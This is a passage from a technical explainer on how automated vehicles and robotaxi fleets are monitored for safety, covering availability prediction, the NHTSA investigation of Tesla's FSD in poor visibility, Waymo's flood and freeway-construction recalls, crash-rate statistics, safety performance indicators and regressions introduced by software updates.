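A car has more time to respond if it can predict where its capability will fall. At 30 metres a second, a sensor that reaches 200 metres gives less than seven seconds' notice of a problem. A map or a weather report can give several minutes.

De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, tested this idea at the software company Zenseact and Delft University of Technology. Their test car was a Volvo XC90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 driver-assistance system. They treated Pilot Assist as a black box and predicted where on the route it would be available.

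Their software divides the route into 10-metre segments and gives each one a score from 0 to 5. Every road condition $i$ has a coefficient $x_i$ between 0, which rules out automation, and 1, which has no effect. The score is their product:

$$A = 5\prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

A roundabout or a missing centre line has a coefficient of 0, roadworks have 0.75, and light rain and congested traffic have 0.83 each. In the standard setting, the software predicts that automation is available if the score is at least 3.76. Light rain alone gives 4.15, which is high enough, but roadworks alone give 3.75 and light rain in congested traffic gives 3.44, which are both too low. The stated reason for the loss of automation is the condition with the lowest coefficient.

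The software then finds the next point on the route where availability changes and uses the expected speed to calculate how long the vehicle will take to reach it. A display shows the driver how long automation will last and gives a first reminder 30 seconds before the predicted end.

The team set the coefficients using engineering judgement and about 20 hours of driving on one route. They then gathered 70 hours of data on another route, with seven drivers who worked for the companies involved. The software correctly identified 97.5% of the stretches where automation was unavailable. Most of its time predictions were within 20 seconds of the true value, and all were within about a minute. Drivers typically switched the automation off 20 to 25 seconds before it would have become unavailable.

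A 20-second error matters when the reminder comes 30 seconds ahead, because it could leave the driver with only 10. Errors were larger on long stretches, but the software updated its predictions as the car approached the end. De Campos and colleagues caution that they had repeatedly corrected the route data, which may explain some of the accuracy. The car had no live weather or traffic data, so they could assess the weather and traffic coefficients only in simulation.

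The larger limitation is that the software mainly predicts whether Pilot Assist reports itself as available, not whether it drives well. If a system stays available in conditions it can't handle, a predictor trained on its availability will make the same mistake.

Still, the idea suits driverless cars, which have no driver to take over at the end of a stretch the system handles well but can choose another route or postpone a trip. The coefficients would need to be based on measured driving errors. The assumption that the effects of different conditions multiply is also worth testing, because rain and heavy traffic together may be worse than the product of their separate effects.

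### Tesla's late warnings

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) shows what happens when a system stays engaged in conditions it can't handle. Because this is a driver-assistance system, its main intended response to a decline is to warn the driver, so the monitor has to detect poor visibility early enough for the driver to respond.

NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. It first described the suspected defect as a failure "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". By March 2026 it had narrowed this to Tesla's degradation detection software, which it suspects of failing to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

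By then NHTSA had identified the nine crashes described earlier, which killed one person and injured another. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on that crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. That update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which implies the other six would probably have happened anyway.

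When NHTSA reviewed Tesla's responses, it found additional crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the system had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same glare or dust can therefore disable both the detection of other vehicles and the warning that detection has become unreliable. A warning just before impact comes too late for the car to stop. At 30 metres a second, a car warned one second before impact has 30 metres left, but emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 56 metres, not counting the driver's reaction time.

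On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. The agency must complete this stage before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks about each stage of the response. Besides the recognition and alert times mentioned earlier, it asks how long the system takes to decide whether to stay engaged, and how much time passes between an alert and disengagement. It also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before handing over control.

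NHTSA asks how Tesla defines and measures "regressions", a term Tesla often uses as a performance metric in documents relevant to the detection software. In ordinary software testing, a regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. NHTSA also requests everything related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of camera-only sensing. The letter does not describe the document's findings.

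In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. These changes may make false alerts less annoying, but they may also lead drivers to miss real ones. NHTSA also asks for any tests Tesla did of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise the need to intervene.

Tesla says in a footnote on its website that the system requires active supervision by the driver and does not make the car autonomous. The company has also said that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed this method or on which cars.

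Some of Tesla's public statements are much bolder than its footnote. The company posted that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and chief executive Elon Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA lists both statements and asks whether they are accurate. A driver who believes them has less reason to watch the road when visibility is poor.

The investigation was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). That month a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the system engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was engaged or that poor visibility contributed. But if his account is right, a warning on the screen would have been a poor safeguard.

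A driverless car has no one at the wheel to warn, so it has to slow down as soon as the range of its sensors shrinks, and stop if it can no longer drive safely at any speed.

### Waymo's flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, detected a hazard but responded too weakly. It came to a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

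With a one-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car at 40 mph needs about 58 metres to stop. The recall report does not give the distance at which the car detected the water, so outsiders can't calculate whether it had room to stop. But the report describes the defect as slowing without stopping after detecting water on higher-speed roads, which suggests a problem with the software's response more than with the brakes or sensors. It does not explain why the software responded that way.

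Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to avoid driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. This resembles the route prediction that De Campos and colleagues tested, except that Waymo applied the restrictions to its whole fleet. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. When it filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy. The restrictions reduce exposure to floods, but a car that encounters an unexpected one must still respond correctly.

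A second Waymo recall covered events like those of 18 May, when seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such events to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that moves away from one hazard can enter a worse one, so its software has to compare the dangers of all the available paths.

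Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips while it worked on the problem but continued the rest of its service. Its new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. In November 2026, however, Waymo filed another recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes, and California banned it from the state's freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Its cars continued to operate on city streets.

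### The cost of an unnecessary stop

Even after the San Antonio flood, a car should not stop every time it is unsure, because a car stopped in a live lane becomes an obstacle for everyone behind it. Driving too cautiously can also cause crashes. Aniculaesei and colleagues cite research suggesting that automated cars hesitate longer than people at junctions, which can lead other drivers to rear-end or sideswipe them.

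A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the reliability of the alarm. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is correct. Suppose that carrying on into a real hazard causes 100 units of harm on average, and that stopping prevents all of this but causes 5 units of harm through the risk of a rear-end crash. Slowing down causes only 0.5 units and prevents 60% of the harm from the hazard. The expected harm is then

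$$100p \ \text{(carry on)}, \qquad 0.5 + 40p \ \text{(slow down)}, \qquad 5 \ \text{(stop)}$$

The car should carry on if the alarm has less than about a 0.8% chance of being correct, slow down if the chance is between that and about 11%, and stop if it is higher. This is why a graded response suits a monitor with many false alarms. If only 1 alarm in 100 is correct, as in the earlier example, stopping each time would do more harm than good, but slowing down would be slightly better than ignoring the alarm.

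The thresholds depend on the place and the hazard. If a stop causes 20 units of harm, perhaps on a fast motorway without a hard shoulder, the car should stop only when the alarm is at least 49% likely to be correct. The threshold is lower for deep water, because slowing down gives little protection to a car that still drives in. If slowing prevents none of the harm, it is never the best choice, and if a stop causes 5 units of harm, the car should stop whenever the chance of impassable water is above 5%. At 8%, a rule designed for ordinary obstacles would slow the car but not stop it. This may or may not be what happened in San Antonio, but it shows why a single alarm level for every place and hazard is not enough.

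The numbers here are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. A company can count the rear-end crashes that follow sudden stops, but it can't directly observe the crashes those stops prevented. It can estimate the prevented crashes by replaying recorded events in simulation, though the estimate depends on how well the simulation predicts other drivers' reactions.

Alarms can also start and stop repeatedly, and a car that slowed down and sped up each time the estimated range crossed 80 metres would be uncomfortable to ride in and hard for other drivers to predict. Engineers can prevent this by using separate thresholds, for example by reducing speed when the range falls below 80 metres and restoring it only after the range has stayed above 100 metres for ten seconds. The delay should apply only to restoring speed, because waiting to speed up makes the trip slightly longer but does not make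 a crash more likely.

Developers face strong pressure to reduce false alarms, because passengers and other drivers notice every unnecessary stop, while a missed hazard usually passes without a crash. Raising the alarm threshold makes the ride smoother at once, but the extra missed hazards may take months to show up in crash data. NHTSA raised this trade-off with Tesla in its July letter, requesting a list of changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, with the number of correct and missed detections for each. Tesla asked for more time to answer this question, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September.

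## Measuring a fleet's performance over time

When a company makes its cars less cautious, the time it takes to detect the extra crashes depends on how rare they are and how far the fleet drives. Pooling data across the fleet provides enough rare crashes to count, but even with a large fleet, detecting a change can take months.

A fleet also allows comparisons that are impossible with one car. Many cars use the same street on the same day, so if one car's lidar receives a fifth fewer returns there than the others, the weather is probably not the reason. If every car brakes hard at one junction, the cause is more likely to be the junction or the map. If only the cars with the newest software do, the software is worth checking. Fleet data can also reveal slow trends, such as a 2% monthly rise in hard braking, which adds up to 27% over a year but would be hard to see in one car's data because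 traffic varies.

These comparisons also produce false alarms. If an engineer tests 1,000 healthy cars and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 50 will look faulty, so the engineer needs to set a stricter threshold or repeat the test on new data.

### Tying a measurement to a claim

UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to connect such measurements to their safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) proposed the definition that the standard now uses. Under this definition, a safety performance indicator (SPI) that crosses its threshold shows that a particular claim in the safety case is false. "Camera 1 misses 1% of pedestrians" is not an SPI, because it leaves out how good the camera has to be when other sensors back it up. Smooth cornering usually isn't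 one either, because it pleases passengers but may have little to do with crashes.

Missed pedestrians are a natural thing to track with an SPI. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a draft of UL 4600 required companies to support their perception claims with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections.

Suppose a safety case claims that the car misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians within its braking distance. To test this, the company picks 100,000 pedestrian encounters at random from the fleet's recordings, and people compare each one with what the car detected at the time. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, they will find 10 misses on average, but could easily find 12 or 13 by chance. The company might therefore consider the claim refuted only at 16 or more misses (1.6 per 10,000), which a system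 at the limit would reach only about 5% of the time.

A count below 16 would not prove the claim. A claim can be false without any indicator crossing its threshold, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. For example, the reviewers might find only 10 misses, all among 2,000 encounters on unlit roads. The car would then miss 1 in 200 pedestrians on those roads while the fleet-wide figure stayed within its limit.

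Measuring a fleet's performance over time requires the cars to record the right data. Schubert and colleagues (2026) describe a process for choosing indicators, which they developed for the autotech.agil prototypes. Safety engineers start from a hazard, such as hitting an undetected pedestrian, and propose a measurement that would reveal it. The specialists who build each function start from its known faults, such as an overheating camera. Coordinators collect the proposals in a shared log and merge duplicates. Each entry has a description, a unit, a range of possible values and, ideally, an estimate of its uncertainty.

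System architects then define an interface for every indicator, specifying the value's source, format and timing. If the hardware or data link can't deliver a value, the team has to find a substitute or do without it. Schubert and colleagues found that the specialists often saw this work as an extra burden until someone explained why the safety engineers needed the data.

The process covers what a car needs to assess itself, and the team leaves fleet-level monitoring to future work. A fleet also has to record which software version produced each value. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a rise in missed pedestrians came from the new version or the old one. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 also requires this record.

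### Early signs of trouble

Crashes are lagging indicators, which reveal a problem after it has done harm. Leading indicators are meant to reveal it earlier. They include hard braking, alarms from runtime monitors and requests for remote assistance, in which a car asks a person for guidance. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Leading indicators are useful mainly because they occur often. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and brakes hard once every 1,000 miles. That makes about 2,000 hard stops a week, and the total typically varies by about 45 by chance. A 10% rise would add 200, so engineers would notice it within a week.

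Interpreting such a rise is harder. Cars may brake hard more often because they follow too closely, or because they now detect hazards they used to miss. Requests for remote assistance may fall because the software handles more scenes correctly, or because it has become overconfident. A higher alarm threshold will produce fewer alarms and less hard braking, even if the cars have become more dangerous.

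UL 4600 recommends comparing the crashes that leading indicators predicted with those that occurred, and adjusting the indicators when the two don't match. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators. One of their monitors raises an alarm when a crash happens without any lower-level indicator having crossed its threshold, which means the early warnings failed. This check is slow for a safe fleet because there are few crashes to compare against the indicators.

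### The statistics of rare events

Engineers usually model crashes with the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is $\lambda$ crashes per mile and the fleet drives $m$ miles, the probability of exactly $k$ crashes is

$$P(N = k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda m}(\lambda m)^k}{k!}$$

Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. A fleet that exactly meets this limit and drives 100 million km has a 63% chance of at least one incident, a 26% chance of two or more and a 2% chance of four or more. A single incident is therefore no reason to reject the claim that the fleet meets the limit, but four would be.

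A record of zero events needs care too. The probability of no crashes is $e^{-\lambda m}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda m$ is about 3. After $m$ miles without an event, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

This is known as the rule of three. It helps interpret the crash data on Waymo's Safety Impact page, where the company reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in both Atlanta and Los Angeles. In Atlanta, its cars had driven about 8.6 million miles without such a crash, so the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious-injury crash, so the Atlanta record is weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of them. The Los Angeles record is strong evidence because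 the cars had driven 67 million miles there, which puts the upper limit at about 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15.

### How long it takes to detect a doubling

Suppose a fleet normally has one serious crash per 5 million miles, and the company wants to know whether a new software version has doubled the rate. Over 50 million miles, it expects 10 crashes at the normal rate and 20 at the doubled rate. If it raises an alarm at 16 or more crashes, the Poisson formula gives about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of detecting the doubling. At 2 million miles a week, the test takes 25 weeks.

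Smaller increases take much longer. To detect a rise by a factor $r$ with the same reliability, the fleet must drive far enough to expect roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64 + \sqrt{r}}{r - 1}\right)^2$$

crashes at its normal rate. The 1.64 is the number of standard deviations that keeps false alarms to 5%.

| Rise in crash rate | Crashes expected at the normal rate | Miles needed | Time at 2 million miles a week |
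|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 50 million | 25 weeks |
| 50% | 33 | 165 million | 19 months |
| 20% | 190 | 940 million | 9 years |

Many software versions are replaced sooner than that. Waymo, for example, recalled software that could drive past a school bus before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists the affected versions as those from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, 11 weeks later. A test that needed 25 weeks would have been less than half finished by then. Waymo's field monitoring found an event on 22 September, about a month after the first affected release, so examining individual events can be much faster than counting crashes.

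The test also takes 25 weeks only if every car gets the new version at once. If only a tenth of the fleet has it, the same test takes 250 weeks. If the rate doubles halfway through the test, perhaps because of another update, the fleet has 15 crashes on average and the chance of an alarm falls to 43%. A company can lower the threshold to react sooner, but this causes more false alarms, and the company probably monitors many indicators at once. With 20 independent indicators, each tested over 25 weeks with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would already have about two false alarms a year.

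### Waymo's published crash rates

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash data of any robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crash rates on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, and counts every crash regardless of fault. The last two columns of this table apply the doubling test to Waymo's own rates, at a pace of 4 million miles a week:

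| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Miles to detect a doubling | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 15 million | 4 weeks |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 34 million | 9 weeks |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 900 million | over 4 years |

The serious-injury figure is based on only about three crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58, so the count is enough to distinguish Waymo's cars from human drivers, but it is far too small to show whether the cars are improving. Waymo also says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

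The human crash rates come from police reports and exclude freeways. Waymo weights them by where in each city its cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It does not adjust for time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, reached a similar result using a different method. The researchers read the descriptions of crashes that robotaxi companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and excluded those that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or involved a car under manual control. They then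 judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each of the remaining 736, and answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

Sixty-four of these crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that this is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as the company had estimated. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on few miles. The study's method is independent of Waymo's, but it relies on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

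Outsiders can't repeat this analysis for other companies because none of them publishes comparable mileage. Tesla had reported 14 crashes for its Austin robotaxi service by early 2026 but often blacks out the descriptions as confidential, according to auto motor und sport's *Waymo vs. Mensch*.

### Why the data do not show a trend

Waymo updates its comparison regularly, but the updates may not show a trend. At 170 million miles, the company reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, 83% fewer crashes with airbag deployments and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. At 220 million miles, EVwire reported that injury crashes were still 82% lower. At 271 million miles, the three reductions were 95%, 82% and 82%, respectively.

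These figures could look steady even if performance had recently changed, because each one covers every mile since the service began. If the injury crash rate had doubled during the last 51 million miles, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

Subtracting one update from the next gives a rough figure for the most recent miles. For airbag crashes, the reduction over the latest 101 million miles is about 80%, compared with 83% before. The crash rate relative to human drivers could therefore have risen by about a fifth, but this estimate uses rounded percentages and only about 33 crashes, so few that chance could easily produce the difference.

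Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023 in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, and the rate is now 0.67. But the earlier rate is based on about three crashes in 7.14 million miles, which is compatible with any true rate from about 0.1 to 1.2.

Where the fleet drives has also changed, which can alter its overall crash rate. Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.56 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. If a company with these rates drove 80% of its miles in Phoenix and 20% in Los Angeles, its overall rate would be 0.62. If it then expanded until Los Angeles made up 60%, the overall rate would rise 19% to 0.74, even though the cars drove no worse in either city. Waymo's mileage has shifted in a similar way. Los Angeles accounted for about 13% of its driverless miles in its three main cities in 2024,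 and for 25% of all the miles it had driven by June 2026.

Seasons also complicate comparisons between software versions. A version released in October drives in darker evenings and often more rain than one released in May. Comparing the same months in successive years helps, but the fleet's cities and software will have changed in between. Running the old and new versions on the same streets in the same weeks removes most of these differences, if the company has enough miles on each.

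A fleet's injury rate also depends on how many people are in the cars. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. An empty car exposes fewer people to injury, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes in its account of the IIHS study, so a growing share of empty miles could lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries. This is a good answer for the comparison with human drivers, and it also makes airbag crashes a better measure than injuries for tracking change over time.

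Changes in reporting can look like changes in safety. Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The federal rules then raised the reporting threshold, so a simple count of reports would fall that month even if the cars drove exactly as before. Counts of crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag are less affected, which is one reason to prefer them. Incomplete logging is harder to correct for. NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

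Waymo's headline results also pool all its software versions. The company correctly says that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and it says that it evaluates each new version before release. But the pooled figure would not show whether one version was worse than the others.

The public data are therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers on surface streets, but no one can tell from them whether the current software is better or worse than last year's. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system of data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Waymo can track its cars' performance more closely because it knows which software version each car was running and records many events that never become crashes.

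### The freeway construction recall

Waymo took its cars off freeways in 2026 after several drove into closed construction zones. It had opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began a review the next day. According to NHTSA's recall report, the committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

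This did not solve the problem, and the seven Bay Area events described earlier followed on 18 May. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. On 8 June, almost three weeks after the cars had left the freeways, the company's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

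By removing freeways, Waymo had narrowed the operational design domain (ODD). Ratiu and colleagues list several ways to restrict a fleet after an SPI violation, including lowering speeds, keeping the cars out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, grounding them all. Waymo's restriction was a sensible middle course because the evidence concerned only freeways. It also took effect long before the new software, which Waymo began to install on 16 June and had put on every driverless car by 29 June.

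Crash statistics would not have revealed the defect in Phoenix. At the time of the recall, federal data listed four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near the area's freeways, none in a construction zone, according to the news report *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. Waymo's public comparison with human drivers excludes freeways because the company has too few freeway miles.

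The 13 events also violate the assumptions of the Poisson model. They fell on only three dates. If they had been independent and spread evenly over those 38 days, the chance of seven falling on the same day would have been about 3 in a million. Cars with the same software that meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake. Clustering makes a simple count less reliable. If crashes came in groups of five, the alarm set at 16 crashes when 10 were expected would have a false-alarm rate of about 14% instead of 5%.

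A driverless car should never drive at speed into a closed lane full of workers, so one such event is enough to start an investigation, and Waymo did not need a statistical test to act. Statistics matter more for deciding whether the repair worked. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to pass 3,000 independent closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that it enters fewer than 1 in 1,000. Miles driven are a poor substitute for closures passed, because a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting a closure.

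The recall report does not give the number of closures the cars had passed when Waymo lifted the restriction in June. Freeway rides resumed for passengers in Phoenix on 29 July, but cars entered closed lanes again, which led to the November recall mentioned earlier.

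## Updating the driving software without making it worse

Waymo's June 2026 software update did not keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. The company halted freeway driving across the United States in November and was still working on another remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. An update can leave the original problem in place, as this one did, or it can break something that used to work. The second kind of failure is harder to notice because nobody is looking for it.

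Most updates follow the same steps. A company selects recordings from its fleet, retrains a model on them, and tests the new version on stored cases and in simulation. It may then run the new version in the background in cars that the old version is still driving. It releases the software to a few cars, then to the rest, watches for problems, and can reinstall the old version if it finds any. A fault can go undetected at any of these steps.

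### Selecting data and retraining

An update often starts with a failure on the road. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. One recording of such a scene isn't enough to train a network, so engineers usually search the fleet's data for similar scenes and ask people to label them.

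That search can only find what the cars saved, and cars tend to save more data when a monitor raises an alarm. If a car never detected a pedestrian who stepped back just in time, it may have saved no record of the event. Labels can also be consistently wrong, and a model that learns the mistake will score well against test labels that contain the same mistake.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that retraining a model on all the old data plus the new still breaks many cases that the old model handled. A network uses largely the same parameters for every scene, so adjusting them to handle smoke can also change its output for a cyclist in clear weather.

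### Why a better average can hide new failures

Machine-learning researchers call a regression on a single test case a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of such cases among all $N$ test cases:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl(\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i,\; \hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\bigr)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer, $\hat{y}_i$ is a model's answer, and the term after the sum is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

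Suppose accuracy rises from 95% to 96% on 1,000 labelled scenes, with 3% of the scenes fixed and 2% newly broken:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 2%, and half of the new version's 40 errors are ones the old version did not make. The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with any negative flip rate from 0% to 4%, because anywhere from none to all of those errors could be new. To measure the rate, engineers have to run both versions on the same scenes and compare the results case by case.

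The comparison is also weak evidence of improvement. Only 50 scenes changed, and if each change were equally likely to be a fix or a regression, at least 30 of the 50 would be fixes about one time in ten. With 10,000 scenes and the same percentages, chance would very rarely produce such a result.

New failures can be more dangerous than old ones. The company knew about many of the old errors and may have tuned a monitor to catch them or kept its cars off certain streets to avoid them. It has no such protection against the 20 new ones. In a driver-assistance system, the driver has learned where the car tends to go wrong. A driver who has watched it manage the same left turn fifty times has little reason to be ready if an update makes it fail there. According to *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026), Bansal and colleagues pointed out that changes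 in a model's behaviour can make people less productive when they work with it.

Some flips matter more than others. If the 30 fixes involve distant parked cars and the 20 new errors involve pedestrians at night, the update has made the car worse, so engineers need to count flips separately for each kind of object and scene.

### Research on reducing negative flips

In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a new model has to recognise more classes than the old one. A car company faces this problem when it adds electric scooters to the objects its software can name. In tests on ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs, 9.15% of the test photographs from the original classes flipped from right to wrong after ordinary retraining.

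Their explanation concerns the margin, which is the gap between the raw score of the correct class $y$ and the highest score of any other class:

$$\gamma = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$$

The network answers correctly when the right class has the highest score. The margin is that class's lead over the next-highest class, and when it is small, a slight change in the network can flip the answer. Adding classes shrinks the margins because the right class has to outscore more alternatives. During training, the team adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes, so the network has to learn wider margins for the old ones. Those wider margins remain when the team removes the bonus.

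This alone would leave the network poor at recognising the new classes, so the team adds distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. The new model learns to match the old model's outputs where those were right, and to match a separately trained model's outputs on the new classes.

This cut the negative flip rate to 6.09%, and the overall error rate was about the same as with ordinary retraining (32.76% against 32.88%). A variant cut the negative flip rate to 6.02% but made more errors overall.

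Another of their comparisons closely resembles the worked example. Ordinary retraining lowered the error rate on the original classes from 25.55% to 22.32%, but it introduced new errors on 6.14% of the photographs, so it must have corrected about 9.4%. An earlier distillation method reduced the new errors to 5.21%.

Averaging the outputs of several networks also reduces negative flips, but it requires a lot of computation. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two further approaches. Developers can train the new model under a limit on negative flips, or they can keep the old model alongside the new one and choose between their predictions case by case. In a car, disagreement between the two models could also serve as a warning, as it does in an ensemble.

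All the percentages above come from sorting photographs, which is much simpler than driving, and even the best methods leave too many flips to ignore. Engineers could save effort if they knew in advance which cases were likely to flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal that would predict flips in language models and found none that worked across different kinds of task. If driving models are similar, engineers cannot check only the scenes in which the new version has low confidence.

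### Simulation and shadow mode

Driving software has to be tested as a whole, because a changed output in one module may not matter, and several changes that are harmless alone may together cause a crash. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs each candidate release through simulated conflicts with other road users, counts the collisions and serious injuries, and compares them with its acceptance criteria. Waymo reuses some scenarios from earlier releases and adds others to reflect changes in the operational design domain.

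Reusing scenarios lets engineers compare software versions. But if they keep adjusting the software until it passes the same scenarios, a pass gradually becomes weaker evidence of how the software will handle other scenarios. Simulated drivers also react only in the ways their programmers allowed for.

Shadow mode uses real traffic instead. The new version receives live sensor data and calculates what it would do, while the old version controls the car. Nobody has to label the data to find the differences, and since a negative flip always involves a disagreement,

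$$\text{NFR} \le \text{share of cases in which the versions disagree}$$

If two versions disagree in 0.1% of scenes, at most 0.1% can be negative flips, so people need to label only the scenes where they disagree. DISCERN, a method that *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reviews, works this way, and it can pass an update without any labels if the versions disagree rarely enough.

Like the comparisons between perception systems described earlier, shadow mode misses any error that both versions make. It is also much better at testing perception than planning. If the new version would have braked a second earlier than the old one, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted, and the rest of it shows the consequences of the old version's choice. Engineers can continue the scene in simulation, but then they are relying on simulated drivers again.

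Running two versions at once can also change their timing. A shadow copy that gets only the spare computing power may respond more slowly than it would if it were controlling the car, or a delay may appear only after release.

### How much of the old evidence still counts

A company that releases software every few weeks would never build up much evidence of safety if each update made the earlier driving record useless. But it can't simply treat 50 million safe miles driven by earlier versions as if the new version had driven them.

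Engineers usually start with an impact analysis. They list the components that changed, trace which other components use their outputs, and mark the claims in the safety case that depend on any of these components. Those claims need new evidence. A new passenger screen should not affect the evidence about braking, but a new perception model affects nearly everything.

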